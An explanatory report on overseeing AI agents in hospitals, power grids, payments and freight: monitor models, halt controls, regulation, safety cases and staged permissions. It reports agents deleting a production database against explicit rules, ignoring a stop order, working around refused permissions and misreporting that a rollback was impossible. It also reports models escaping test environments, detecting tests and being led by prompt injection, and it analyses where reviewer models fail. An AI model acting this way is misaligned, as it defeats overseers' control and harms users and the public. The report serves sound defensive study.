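A second model can review all 500 actions without fatigue. The best clinical test of such review is Ghafouri's fault-injection study of November 2026, which included the deleted laboratory checks described earlier. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of correct agent runs, each with one of eight types of error. Six openly available models then judged the faulty and correct runs separately.

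| Inserted error | Faulty runs | Average judge caught | Majority of judges caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 95% | 95% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% |
| Missing order reported as done | 60 | 80% | 90% |
| Decision that contradicts a laboratory result | 60 | 78% | 85% |
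| False statement of a value in the record | 60 | 49% | 35% |

The judges were good at catching errors in a single entry but worse at catching errors that required comparing different parts of the run. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations for "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge had noted that a reported value contradicted the record but passed it anyway. MedGemma, a model with medical training, missed four of the nine most dangerous overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

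To avoid rewarding a judge that flags everything, Ghafouri scored the difference between two rates:

Δ = P(flag | faulty run) − P(flag | correct run)

Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of correct runs and scored about zero. When they saw the whole run, including the record system's actual replies, they scored 0.75. Showing them the agent's own reasoning didn't raise the overall score and made false values harder to detect.

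When only 1% of actions are faulty, even a good judge raises mostly false alarms. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be genuine. Over 500 actions, it would raise about 17 warnings, about four of them genuine. A person could investigate 17 warnings a day, so such a model could select which actions a person checks. However, the judges were tested on errors that came one at a time in short tasks on a simulated record system, and real errors may be harder to spot. The judges also read completed runs, so a hospital would have to hold each order until the judge had finished its review.

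### Why a second reviewer may add little

Combining all six judges raised the score only from 0.81, for the best judge alone, to about 0.85, because they largely missed the same errors. Adding a conventional program that checked fixed rules helped more. The program caught only 71% of the errors by itself, but it found every skipped laboratory check and every missing order. Together, the program and a majority of the judges caught 97%.

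Anthropic's experiment had a similar overlap. The second model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked to 943.

A reviewer's test score can be especially misleading if the reviewer relies on the same evidence as the agent. Suppose half of an agent's harmful actions come from bad reasoning and half from false information, such as an outdated letter. A reviewer who reads the same letter might catch 90% of the actions caused by bad reasoning and none of those caused by false information, or 45% overall. That reviewer would still score 90% on a test with accurate records. Ghafouri's judges had accurate records, so their scores don't measure this failure. A doctor who approves an order based on the agent's summary has the same weakness as a second model that shares the agent's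 evidence.

It can also help to keep the agent's explanations from the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that receives the user's requests and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it towards approval. An early version still missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent overstepped. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the reviewing model on high-stakes infrastructure.

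### Stopping and undoing

Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking, and continued after she told it to stop. The model received her order only as more text. A dependable halt control works outside the model, by cancelling the agent's credentials or blocking its calls at a policy enforcement point.

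The stop control also has to reach sub-agents and actions already in a queue. Switching off a finance agent on Tuesday doesn't cancel a payment it scheduled for Wednesday, and a vendor cloud may keep sending an agent's last command to 100,000 batteries. A sudden halt can also do harm. If it comes after the agent has cancelled a patient's old drug order but before it has created the new one, the patient gets no drug. Staff therefore need a plan for finishing or reversing half-completed tasks.

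Refusing one action may not stop an agent from pursuing the same goal. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, but the agent continued with another approach. Anthropic's system limits this by stopping the agent after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, and calling for a person. If nobody is available, it ends the session.

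No halt button would have saved PocketOS's database, which the agent deleted in nine seconds. A delay could have. If t is the time people need to notice an action and cancel it, a delay of length D helps only when

t < D

Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions easily meets this condition if the customer receives a notice, but it is useless if the notice goes to an inbox that only the agent reads. Delays can also cause harm when an overloaded power line or a patient in cardiac arrest needs immediate action.

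Some actions can be reversed for a while even without a deliberate delay. A pharmacist can cancel an order until the nurse gives the dose, and a broker can cancel a release code until the driver leaves. After that, a new command may correct the record but not reverse the harm. A utility can reconnect a line within minutes, but it can't undo an electrocution. The gym agent could cancel a stranger's place on the waiting list but couldn't restore it.

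*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests adding a statement to permission prompts about whether the user could recover from the action. This would help reviewers concentrate on irreversible actions, where approval is the last chance to prevent harm. The information should come from the system that holds the data, because the agent can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly said that a rollback was impossible.

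## What do regulators and security agencies already require?

Few binding rules in the four sectors mention AI agents. Binding rules apply to an agent mainly because a hospital, utility, broker or bank is responsible for what its software does. Nearly all the documents that deal with agents directly are non-binding advice.

### Binding rules, sector by sector

| Rule | Main demand | Does it reach an agent's individual actions? | Status in December 2026 |
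|---|---|---|---|
| **Grids:** NERC operating standards | Keep the high-voltage grid within safe limits | Yes, through their results | Binding |
| **Grids:** NERC Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards | Control who can reach and change control systems | Access and changes to systems, but not each command | Binding |
| **Hospitals:** FDA device rules | Show that medical software is safe and effective | No, they cover the product | Binding; new guidance on exemptions in January 2026 |
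| **Hospitals:** HIPAA Security Rule | Identify users, limit access and keep logs | It covers the record of an action, not its safety | Binding; stricter version proposed in January 2025 |
| **Payments:** US Regulation E | Limit consumers' losses from unauthorized transfers | Yes, afterwards | Binding |
| **Payments:** EU payment services law | Get the payer's consent and refund unauthorized payments | Yes, before and afterwards | Binding; lawmakers agreed on a replacement in November 2025, which does not apply yet |
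| **Payments:** US guidance on bank model risk | Test and monitor models | No | Advice; new version in April 2026 |
| **Freight:** US driving-hours rules | Limit driving and protect drivers from pressure to exceed the limits | Only some messages and bookings | Binding |
| **Freight:** US automatic train braking rules | Stop trains before certain collisions | They limit the effect of a bad schedule | Binding on many main lines |

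The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for the high-voltage grid. If an agent opened the wrong line and overloaded another, those standards would require the utility to correct the problem in time, just as if a person had caused it.

NERC's rules about people are harder to apply to software. Certified operators must staff the real-time desks, and people with access to important control systems need background checks. NERC also requires extra protection, including multi-factor login, when a person connects to those systems remotely. That requirement doesn't cover automatic communication between machines, and an agent's connection could arguably count as either kind of access. The standards generally don't cover local distribution networks, so they may not apply at all to a vendor cloud that controls 100,000 home batteries.

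The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided that they can review the basis for its advice themselves. An agent that creates active orders on its own would have trouble qualifying for this exemption, because no clinician reviews the order before it takes effect. Scheduling and billing software is generally exempt too, even though an agent that moves the wrong appointment can delay a diagnosis.

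The HIPAA Security Rule requires a unique identifier for each user and a record of activity in systems that hold health data. An agent that works inside a doctor's session undermines both. The rule protects health data but doesn't regulate treatment, so a hospital could log the doubled digoxin dose perfectly and still give it to the patient.

In freight, US rules forbid brokers and shippers from threatening to withhold business from drivers who refuse to break the driving-hours limits. A broker's AI agent that made such a threat could put the broker in violation. But the rules on driving hours and train braking are meant to prevent crashes, and don't require a broker to check whether a pick-up change came from the real carrier.

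### Who pays for an unauthorized payment

Payment law affects individual actions most directly because it determines who bears the loss from each one. Under Regulation E, a US consumer who reports a stolen card or login within two business days generally loses at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank statement can lose everything taken after the 60 days.

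An agent makes it harder to say what "unauthorized" means. If a consumer gives a card or login to another person who then spends more than agreed, the official interpretation makes the consumer fully liable until they tell the bank to stop. If this applied to agents, the consumer would bear the loss when an agent misread a request. But after a prompt injection, the consumer could argue that a thief had made the payment through the agent. The rule refers to a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation, so a court might decide that the interpretation doesn't cover software. The US banks that have warned customers about agents' errors are relying on a plausible reading of a rule written without agents in mind.

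Businesses have less protection. If a US bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure, it can usually make a business customer bear the loss from a transfer. An accounts-payable agent with valid credentials would normally pass that procedure.

EU law requires more checks before a payment is made. For most online payments, the customer must confirm their identity in two ways, and the approval is valid only for one amount and one payee. Many payments below €30 are exempt, as are payments to payees on the customer's trusted list. Since October 2025, euro-area banks must also check that the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer, which could catch a thief who presents their own account as a supplier's. But companies can opt out of this check when they submit payments in batches, as an accounts-payable agent is likely to do.

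An EU bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. Customers can lose that protection if they are grossly negligent, and a bank might argue that giving an agent a login qualifies.

US bank supervisors have long told banks to test and monitor the models behind decisions such as lending. The guidance they issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, so banks have to decide how much of that testing to apply to an agent that moves money.

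### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is intended as a "safety component" in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, build in automatic logging and human oversight, and make them accurate and secure. Organisations that use the systems must keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the systems.

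These duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers agreed during 2026 to postpone them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to sell early.

The Act might also not cover many agents. Its introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a water pressure monitor. An agent that schedules power outages is part of ordinary operations, so it might not qualify, even though a bad schedule could black out a city. The formal definition is broader and includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so a utility could argue either way. Freight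 booking and ordinary payments are not on the high-risk list.

### Advice for control systems

In their December 2025 principles, CISA and its partners warn against letting language models make safety decisions because the models can produce plausible but false information that an operator might use. The agencies also tell operators to consider whether an established technology would work before they choose AI.

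Their most concrete advice concerns the direction in which data travels. They prefer that a plant push selected data out of the control network, ideally through a one-way connection and an audited holding area, instead of giving an AI system standing access into it. For a utility that wants an agent to plan transformer repairs, this could work as follows:

1. The control network sends temperature readings to a database outside it every hour.
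2. The agent reads the database and recommends an inspection of one transformer.
3. An engineer reviews the recommendation through the utility's normal process for approving changes.
4. The engineer schedules a crew.

A prompt injection could spoil the recommendation but couldn't open a breaker, because the agent has no path back into the control network. The design also limits the agent to level 2 on the autonomy scale, which rules out most of the write access such an agent might otherwise have.

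The principles don't forbid AI that controls equipment, but the agencies recommend limiting active control without a human in the loop and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation. Staff need to keep their manual skills for when this happens. Logs should distinguish the AI from human users and ordinary machines, which would reduce attribution loss.

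The agencies also want operators to demand that vendors disclose any AI in their products and let customers switch it off, though small utilities may lack the bargaining power to do this. The agencies acknowledge that most technical standards for AI are designed for office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards for control equipment.

### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

In the May 2026 guidance that includes the procurement scenario, ASD's ACSC and its partners go further, advising organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where many tasks are risky and sensitive.

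Their main recommendations for controlling agents are:

- **Identity:** Give each agent its own cryptographic keys, keep a register of approved agents and refuse access to any that are not in it.
- **Credentials:** Use credentials that expire when the job is done, and issue those for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.
- **Checks:** Have a central service decide on every request when the agent makes it. An approval from start-up would no longer be enough.
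- **Approval:** Require a person's consent before high-impact actions such as deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators decide which actions qualify, not the agent.
- **Reversibility:** Classify actions by impact, likelihood and how easily staff could undo them, and keep a way to return to an earlier state.
- **Logs:** Deny agents write access to logs, and hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

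The approval rule would have stopped the deletion at PocketOS if Railway had enforced it. It would have helped with the digoxin order only if the hospital counted a dose change as high-impact and the doctor then noticed the problem.

The agencies would accept approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. This is one of their weaker recommendations, because the six models in Ghafouri's tests largely missed the same errors.

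The agencies describe controls for high-stakes tasks because they expect organisations to start with low-risk ones and expand an agent's access and autonomy as evaluations justify it. But they warn that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security, so an organisation may have no dependable way to tell when to give an agent more access or autonomy.

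Some managers may not know that the guidance restricts agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. CISA's (2026) email announcing the guidance repeated the advice against broad access but left out this restriction.

### NIST's work on agent standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to fill the gap in standards through its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports US leadership in international standards bodies, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, began by asking how an organisation might identify an agent and what information that identity needs to include, in a February draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026).

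NIST has since argued that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them. This is similar to the Five Eyes advice and to the designs that worked well in tests of narrow permissions.

The results so far are mostly groundwork, and none of the documents binds a hospital or a utility. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting access tokens, which apply to software generally. A blog series on agent identity followed, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and their remedies, which is open for comment until 18 December.

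NIST also planned listening sessions on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors. The law firm Pillsbury lists the sectors as financial services, health care and education, which leaves out power and freight.

### Preparing for incidents

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions. They followed a summer in which several AI companies' models escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, trace the work further back to the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident response plans.

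NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It calls advanced AI "super intelligence", the US government's preferred term. To prepare, an organisation should limit each agent's access, route any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and rehearse its response. It should also expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, as the gym agent did. Outsiders need a way to report problems, for example when another customer's agent has cancelled their booking.

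Johnson adds that the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to restrain a model, and want senior executives involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they "may also apply to deployers". The definition of a control incident includes unauthorized payments and unauthorized movement of physical equipment, but only when the agent's action is "uninstructed". This excludes actions caused by a prompt injection, which the agencies treat as instructed by the attacker.

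| Case | Control incident under the October definition? |
|---|---|
| PocketOS's agent deletes the database | Yes, it broke explicit rules with nobody directing it to |
| A stranger's email leads an agent to pay $450 | No, the attacker instructed it |
| An agent doubles the digoxin dose from an old letter | Probably not, since a doctor asked it to update the list |
| An agent opens line 2 because of a typing error | Probably not, since it followed the work order |

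The definition makes sense for AI companies that want to study models acting against their instructions. A hospital or utility that counted only these incidents would miss much of the harm its agents could do, so it would also need to count prompt injections and actions that were permitted but unsafe.

### How current deployments compare

| Deployment | What the agent may do | Fit with the advice |
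|---|---|---|
| California's grid operator | Recommend whether to approve outages | Good, because people decide |
| Microsoft's cloud network | Write to office and monitoring systems, and recommend fixed playbooks for the network | Good, because it cannot change critical equipment directly |
| Doctronic, Phase 1 | Prepare renewals that a practitioner authorizes | Mixed: a person approves each one, but the task is sensitive |
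| Doctronic, Phases 2 and 3 as planned | Send renewals before any practitioner reviews them | Poor, if a renewal counts as high-impact |
| C.H. Robinson | Price, book and schedule freight, probably with little review of each step | Unclear, because "low-risk" has no fixed meaning |

The grid operator and Microsoft stay close to the advice, probably because their engineers had their own reasons to keep agents away from live equipment. This doesn't show that the guidance changed either one's plans. Freight is harder to judge because the same company may use agents both for quotes, where one error costs a broker little, and for release codes, where one error can make a shipper lose the whole load.

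### Too strict or too weak?

Taken literally, the Five Eyes guidance would keep agents away from nearly all the tasks hospitals and utilities might most want them to do. This has drawbacks. Idaho National Laboratory rated the consequences of locating grid faults without AI as high, and a patient who can't get a doctor's appointment may run out of medicine while an agent that could renew the prescription goes unused. A strict ban could also encourage staff to use unapproved agents with their own logins, which would be harder to monitor. The agencies' best defense is that the limit is temporary, until standards and tests improve, but they don't give a date or say how they will judge when the standards are good enough.

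The opposite complaint is that voluntary advice has the least effect on the organisations that most need it. An organisation that bears only part of the loss from an accident can still profit from giving AI agents broad access. Advice doesn't change that incentive, but a law that made the organisation pay the full loss could.

The people who bear the rest of the loss have little say in whether an organisation follows the advice. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The power grid offers a precedent for stronger rules. NERC's reliability standards were voluntary at the time of the August 2003 blackout, and investigators found that companies involved had violated several of them. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005.

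Both complaints have merit, because they concern different parts of the advice. "Low-risk tasks only" would make a poor law, since companies would argue over every task and some useful ones would stop. Separate identities, a check on each request and logs that an agent can't edit are better candidates. They don't require anyone to judge the task, and Microsoft's checks added almost no delay. Regulators could require all three without waiting for better research, although small hospitals and utilities would need the rule to bind their suppliers too. Requiring an agent to be safe enough for a particular job would be much harder to write into law, because the regulator would first have to decide what counts as proof.

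## What evidence should a sector demand before granting control?

Several dangerous industries already have a format for setting out such proof, called a safety case. It is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A safety case has four parts:

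- The claim states what is safe and within what limits.
- The argument divides the claim into smaller claims that together support it.
- The evidence consists of the tests, records and calculations behind each smaller claim.
- The assumptions are whatever must be true for the evidence to count, although nobody has proved it.

### A safety case for moving appointments

Suppose a hospital wants its agent to move routine outpatient appointments without approval. The hospital claims that a clinician would have refused fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's moves. A short version of the case might look like this:

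| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can move only routine appointments, by at most 14 days | Tests in which the scheduling system refuses every other request | The agent has no other route into the schedule |
| A 14-day delay rarely harms these patients | Records of patients whose appointments staff moved in past years | The "routine" label is correct and up to date |
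| Someone will notice a bad move and undo it in time | A trial with planted bad moves | Patients read their messages, and an earlier slot is still free |
| One fault can't affect many patients | Tests of a limit of 20 moves a day | The limit counts every agent and session |

If the hospital extends the agent's permission from rescheduling appointments to medication orders, it can no longer assume that someone will notice an error in time. Patients know their old appointment date and have days to complain about the new one, but a nurse may give a wrong dose within the hour, few patients would recognise it, and nobody can take it back. The hospital also can't rely on labels, because doctors mark appointments as routine but don't mark in advance which doses are harmless. Years of correct rescheduling would show that the agent's login and logs work, but almost nothing about whether it chooses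 safe doses.

A safety case can also turn into paperwork for a decision managers have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because its writers assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. People may make the same assumption about an agent with a good record. A hospital should give the draft safety case to a reviewer who gains nothing from approval and ask them to attack its assumptions first.

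### What a clean test run can prove

Let p be the chance that an agent fails in any one trial. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a hospital can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. For the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 such trials, or about 47,000 trials if one of them fails.

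Collecting that many trials can take a long time. An agent that handles 60 appointment requests a day would need 500 days to reach 30,000. An agent that switches power lines five times a day would need more than 16 years.

Engineers who build protective equipment have the same problem. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as an automatic shutdown, each level is a range for the chance that it fails when needed. For equipment that works continuously, each level is a range of dangerous failures per hour. The 3/n rule gives the amount of clean testing needed to show that equipment is at least within each range:

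| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Clean emergency trials | Clean running time for continuous equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 34,000 years |

Engineers can spread the running time over many identical units, but testing alone still can't establish the higher levels, so the standard also requires strict methods of design and review. Those methods suit a shutdown program that engineers can read line by line, but not a language model, because nobody can work out its behaviour by reading it. A utility would do better to seek a safety integrity level for the relay, interlock or consequence check around the agent rather than for the agent itself.

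Such a check also reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose tests show that an agent proposes a dangerous action less than once in 1,000 requests, and that a separate check misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous actions. If the two fail independently, a dangerous action gets through less than once in 100,000 requests. Showing this would take about 3,300 trials without a failure, compared with 300,000 to show the same rate for the agent alone. But if both rely on the same false data, they don't fail independently, and the true rate could be close to 1 in 1,000.

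### Why the real failure rate may be higher

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial is a fresh, random sample of the work the agent will do. In Xia's tests on a simulated grid, three Claude models handled a total of 174 unsafe requests without a violation. The rule puts the upper bound on the violation rate at 1.7%, and Xia reports a slightly more cautious 2.1%. But the 174 requests came from only 29 grid situations, each tested with two kinds of attack on three models. If the models tend to fail in the same situations, the evidence is worth closer to 29 trials, and the bound rises to about 10%.

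Attackers search for the one message in 30,000 that works and then send it repeatedly, rather than choosing inputs at random. Even the designer of a check can misjudge what attackers will find. Before running attacks tailored to the improved gate, Xia predicted that at least 90% would distort the calculated voltage rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% stayed within that limit.

Conditions can change even without an attacker. Xia tuned several gates to refuse 10% of safe requests on one half of the test cases, but they refused 15–18% on the other half. Both halves came from the same simulated network, so the gap could be much larger on a real grid in a new season. Stewart and colleagues list this kind of drift as a risk for models trained on past grid data.

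A new version of the model can also make the old trials irrelevant. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, an agent that handles 60 requests a day completes only about 5,400 trials on each version, too few to show that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,800. Some recent models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, so a hospital should include unannounced checks of the agent's ordinary work.

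### Granting authority in stages

Because test results can't rule out a rare failure, the organisation also has to limit what one failure could cost. Let r be the number of actions the agent may take each day, m the largest possible loss from each, and D the number of days before someone would notice a problem. Then

greatest loss = r · m · D

An agent allowed to make 20 payments a day of up to $500 each could lose up to $70,000 if staff check the accounts weekly, or $10,000 if they check daily. These maximums hold even if an attacker controls the agent, provided that software outside the model enforces the payment limits.

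A staged grant combines the two approaches by letting the possible loss grow only as evidence accumulates. The table applies it to the appointment agent, with illustrative numbers.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Limit on possible loss | Withdrawal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay: the agent handles copies of past requests | A reviewed safety case | No patient affected; the copies contain no names | It tries to break a limit in the safety case |
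| 2. Shadow running: it proposes moves for live requests, but staff decide without seeing them | 3,000 clean replays from all seasons | No appointment moved; read-only access | It proposes to move an urgent patient |
| 3. Draft for approval: a clerk releases each move | Three months of shadow running without such a proposal | One bad move per mistaken approval | Clerks approve more than one in ten planted errors |
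| 4. Bounded action: it moves routine appointments alone | 3,000 clean drafts and a successful test of the stop control | 20 moves a day, each by up to 14 days | It moves an urgent patient, gets around a limit or receives a new model |
| 5. Wider action: it handles all 60 requests a day | 3,000 clean moves and a successful day without the agent | 60 moves a day, with daily checks | Any stage 4 trigger, or a rise in complaints |

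After a trigger, the agent goes back at least one stage until staff have found the cause and gathered new evidence.

Each stage has a limitation. Past records show what happened to the patient after the clerk's choice, but not what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Shadow running reveals little about attacks, because nobody gains by attacking an agent that can't act. In the draft stage, the hospital has to count the agent's mistakes before clerks correct them, or it will measure the clerks and the agent together.

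The standard for moving to the next stage also matters. Stewart and colleagues suggest 99% accuracy for grid functions, which would take about 300 trials without an error to support. That many trials might be enough for sending outage messages but is far too few for operating a breaker.

Some triggers should work automatically. Stewart and colleagues report that some utilities run "watchdog" software that tracks an AI system's processing time and the quality of its input data, and raises an alert when either looks abnormal. A watchdog could also move the agent back a stage.

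### Permissions that shrink with the evidence

Most of these triggers respond after something has gone wrong. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that an agent should also lose permissions when the evidence behind them lapses, even if it has made no mistake. The system links each permission to the evidence that supports it. A piece of evidence e counts at time t only if

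Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

The symbol ∧ means that both conditions must hold, and Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A report of last month's test can still be accurate but no longer apply because the supplier has replaced the model. The system determines which safety claims the evidence still supports, and the organisation's policy sets permissions based on those claims. Permissions can expand again when new evidence arrives, but never beyond a limit that a person has set.

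Shajari's main example is a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. When prices swing more widely than they did in the tests, the agent is allowed to place only simulated trades of under $1,000, with human approval, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. In the hospital, a flu outbreak might fill every clinic, leaving no earlier slot free if the agent makes a bad move. The agent would then go back to drafting moves for approval until slots opened up.

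The design also addresses stale permissions. Each time an agent's permissions change, the system gives them a new version number. If the system approved an order under version 41 but the current version is 42 when the order leaves the queue, the order needs new approval.

Shajari built a prototype and tested it with a simulated broker. The prototype cut the agent's permissions when market conditions changed, restored them afterwards, ignored irrelevant changes and rejected an outdated order. The tests didn't cover gradual expansion or any field besides trading. The prototype checked orders at its own gateway, so it couldn't stop one that had already gone to the broker.

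The design works only if someone lists the conditions each piece of evidence depends on and the software detects when they change. If nobody at the hospital had listed free slots as a condition, the flu outbreak would not affect the agent's permission. A small organisation could get part of the benefit more simply by giving each permission an expiry date and tying it to one version of the model.

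### Testbeds and outside testers

A utility can't safely test attacks on its live grid, and a small one can't afford to build a realistic copy. In April 2026, the US Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced Mjölnir, a testbed for AI models used in energy operations, planning and grid management. FedScoop reports that Mjölnir compares models on equal terms to show which are most robust and by what margin.

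In July the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduced Stormbreaker, which extends Mjölnir to language models and agents. A standard benchmark changes only the model, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and surroundings. Stormbreaker lets a tester change one of these at a time and measure the effect. It can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. Knowing where the model fails is more useful to a utility than a pass mark, because operators can set the agent's limits well short of that point.

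Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats* describes a separate project's plan to put AI into emulated energy systems and simulate attacks on them.

No shared testbed can reproduce each utility's own mistakes, such as an overstated line rating or a customer recorded on the wrong phase, so each utility also needs to run the agent in shadow mode on its own data. Stewart and colleagues add that certification is difficult because no standard method exists for testing whether AI is safe on the grid in all scenarios.

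The other sectors have less to build on. Researchers have simulated hospital record systems and run copies of payment software, but the companies' figures on freight agents don't cover errors.

Whatever the sector, suppliers shouldn't be the only ones to test their own products. An outside tester should use cases the supplier hasn't seen, attack the exact version and settings the customer will run, and be free to report failures to the customer. Xia followed part of this practice by finalizing the attack method before opening a fresh set of cases.

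### Can people take the work back?

A withdrawal trigger is useful only if the organisation can manage without the agent. Idaho National Laboratory's *GRAINS Workshop 2026 Guiding Questions* (2026) includes questions about whether participants can isolate or remove a failed AI system without shutting down operations, and how much this depends on a person being in the right place at the right time.

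Many industrial operators can't be sure they could keep running safely without their central control systems. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 696 practitioners by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. Only 15% said their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without those systems, while 34% said they partly could and 40% didn't know.

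The organisations' security chiefs were far more confident. All of those surveyed expected their organisations to keep running if attackers compromised the entire office network, although the sample was smaller and the question somewhat different. Their exercises may explain some of the gap, because only 58% required plant managers and front-line operators to take part. Jason Christopher, who wrote the survey report, warned against treating an untested assumption as a capability.

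These figures probably overstate the difficulty of switching off an agent, because the utility would still have its ordinary control system. But that system helps less if the utility has cut staff or let their skills fade. In the survey, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

Stewart and colleagues want AI on the grid to hand control to operators or simple rules when its output looks wrong or its confidence is low, as an autopilot hands control to pilots. But a sudden handover can itself be dangerous. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew misread the situation and stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people aboard. An organisation should therefore practise handovers during normal operations, for instance by switching the agent off without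 notice once a quarter and measuring how long staff take to catch up.

### The human baseline and the cost of waiting

Hospitals don't require a new clerk to complete 30,000 clean trials. If, once in every 500 requests, a hospital's clerks make a move that a clinician would refuse, an agent that completes 1,500 clean trials is probably no worse. Requiring the agent to show a rate of 1 in 10,000 could leave patients with the less reliable service.

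For a fair comparison, the agent and the clerks should handle similar requests, because an agent that gets only the easy ones will look better than it is. The hospital should also count the errors that remain after its usual checks, since a pharmacist may catch a doctor's typical mistakes more easily than an agent's.

An agent with the same average error rate as human staff can still do much more harm in a single day. Twenty clerks usually make different mistakes at different times, but after a faulty update an agent could mishandle every request until someone stops it. The human error rate is therefore a reasonable standard for an agent's average performance, but the limit on possible losses must be based on its worst day.

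Waiting has a cost too. Stewart and colleagues expect that, without AI to locate faults, power cuts could be larger and repairs slower, and that crews could take longer to find fallen lines where wildfires are a danger. Let N be the number of actions a year, h the rate of harmful errors by staff and a the rate for the agent. A year's delay then causes this many extra harmful errors:

N · (h − a)

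Suppose a hospital handles 20,000 requests a year and its clerks err once in 500. If the agent errs once in 1,000, delaying it for a year means 20 extra bad moves. If it errs once in 100, the delay prevents 160. The hospital doesn't know the agent's error rate at the start, and shadow running is a way to estimate it with relatively few extra bad moves.

The draft stage also reduces the harm from waiting to grant control, because the agent already does most of the work and staff only check it. Delay does the most harm where no one is available to do the task, or where approval takes too long to be useful.

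### Minimum evidence by sector and action

The table synthesizes the sources in this and earlier sections, and no regulator has adopted it. The trial counts come from the 3/n rule, and the levels refer to the five-level autonomy scale, from read-only access (1) to free action (5). Every row also assumes that the agent has its own identity, a log it can't edit, a tested stop control and staff who can take over.

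| Sector | Action | Highest level for now | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Move a routine appointment | 4 | 3,000 clean drafts, a daily limit, and a trial showing that patients or staff notice bad moves |
| Hospitals | Renew or change a medication order | 3 | Dose checks against recent test results, and reviewers who catch planted errors |
| Hospitals | Change ventilation, power or door locks | 2 | Tests of fixed safety limits that the agent can't change |
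| Power grids | Text customers about an outage | 4 | 300 clean drafts and regular sampling |
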